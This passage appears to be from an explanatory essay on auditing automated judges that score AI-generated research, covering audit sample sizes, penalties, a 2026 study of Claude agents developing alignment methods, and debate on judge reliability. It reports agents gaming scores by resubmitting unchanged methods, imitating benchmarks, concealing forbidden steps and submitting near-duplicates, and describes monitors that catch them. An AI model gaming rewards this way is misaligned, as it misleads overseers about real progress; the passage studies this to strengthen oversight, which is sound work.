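Experts can't score every draft, but they can check whether a given automated score still reflects the same quality as it did at the start of training. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the FARS papers, checking claims against the code, logs and raw outputs. Of these reviews, 44.0% described some failure of integrity but only 16.7% recorded a formal violation, so an audit that counted only formal violations would have missed most of the problems.

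The size of the sample depends on how noisy the comparison is. Let $D$ be the automated score minus an expert's score for the same paper, on a ten-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

papers, where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of $D$. Three things contribute to that variance:

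- The expert's individual opinion and generosity add about 1.5, going by the NeurIPS 2014 scores.
- Random variation between runs of a fairly steady language model adds 0.25.
- Lasting disagreement between the model and the opinion that experts share adds about 1.0, if the two vary equally widely and correlate at 0.6.

With a total of 2.75, detecting a half-point gap takes about 86 papers:

| Average gap | Papers needed with one expert each | Papers needed with three experts each |
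|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 22 | 14 (42 reviews) |
| 0.5 points | 86 | 55 (165 reviews) |
| 0.25 points | 345 | 220 (660 reviews) |

It is cheaper to have one expert read each paper than three, as long as different experts read different papers.

A constant gap does no harm in training, but a growing one is a warning sign. Detecting that the gap has grown by half a point from one stage of training to another takes about 172 papers at each stage, because the average gap is uncertain at both.

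Averages can also hide rare failures. If one paper in 100 uses a trick that earns an undeserved top score, the average barely moves, and a random audit needs about 300 papers for a 95% chance of including one. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a tool for overseeing automated research, suggests concentrating human review on borderline papers. That makes sense for deciding which papers to release, but papers that exploit the judge will tend to rank at the top. A better plan would combine a random sample with extra audits of the highest-scoring papers.

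Audits can also discourage gaming if they carry a penalty. Suppose a trick adds one point to a draft's score, experts audit 5% of drafts, and they notice the trick half the time. The penalty must then exceed 1 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 40 points for the trick to lose points on average. Without penalties, audits would have to be far more common. In the main example from Liu and colleagues, aiming at acceptance becomes worthwhile once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, so if all of them were superficial, careful audits would have to replace three quarters of them. However, penalties also push an agent toward tricks that auditors can't see.

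### Replacing the reviewer with a measured outcome

When a developer can measure a research result directly, nobody needs to score the paper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this at Anthropic in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score from three to five safety benchmarks.

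For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

and the agent's reward was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting one weak benchmark.

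Chen and colleagues added several other safeguards. They disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities and hid one benchmark from the agents completely. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing any results, and a monitoring model rejected code that broke the rules or didn't match the description.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is much stronger evidence than a second reviewer's approval, because the agents never received a score from that benchmark. The methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results.

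Agents still tried to cheat. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and may have missed more. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks or concealed a forbidden step.

A good score doesn't always mean that a run went well. In another set of experiments, teams of four to six Claude agents worked on alignment tasks in runs of about 16 hours, each with a couple of hundred submissions. In one run, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought it had gone well, but the logs showed that one agent had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to benefit from noise in the score. In another run, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post that language models would score. After about 150 submissions, the content had barely changed, and all the agents were resubmitting the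 same text, hoping for a lucky score.

In the most successful run, the metric failed and the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests for themselves and used them to improve their methods. The researchers suspect that without a score to raise, the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task. This is one case, although a repeat run went much the same way. The researchers also found the runs hard to evaluate by any method they tried, partly because the agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as a run went on.

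Measured outcomes therefore work best when a good benchmark already exists. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because they had good benchmarks, and contrast these problems with alignment problems where success is hard to measure.

### Must a judge be sound before anyone uses it?

Researchers disagree about how good an automated judge has to be before people rely on it. Baumann and colleagues argue against automating peer review without rigorous evaluation first. Wang and colleagues' survey supports stricter tests, because tests on a fixed set of papers can overstate a judge's reliability once authors can observe the judge and adapt. Such tests can overstate the reliability of defences against hidden instructions in the same way.

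In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman (2026) objects to waiting for a judge that nobody can game, because any automated policy that directs reviewers' attention can be gamed. Meanwhile, the number of papers keeps growing. The journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives 500 every 19 days. Hullman would let AI help human reviewers as long as its developers state what each check assumes about good science and which behaviour it will encourage.

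Hullman also separates basic integrity checks, such as searching for invented references, from checks that stand in for scientific quality, such as whether the authors registered their plans in advance. Invented references are a real fault, but good exploratory work may have no registered plan. If reviewers start to require one, authors may neglect theory and exploration.

Hullman is probably right that no judge will ever be impossible to game. But that argument concerns conferences, where a person reads the AI's findings before deciding, whereas an agent in training may receive thousands of scores that nobody checks. The judge should therefore be tested at least once before training begins. A developer could use it to pick the best of many drafts, then ask experts to score the winners and a random set of the other drafts. If the judge overrates the winners by half a point more than it overrates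 the others, about 172 drafts in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, which would require roughly 350 expert reviews.
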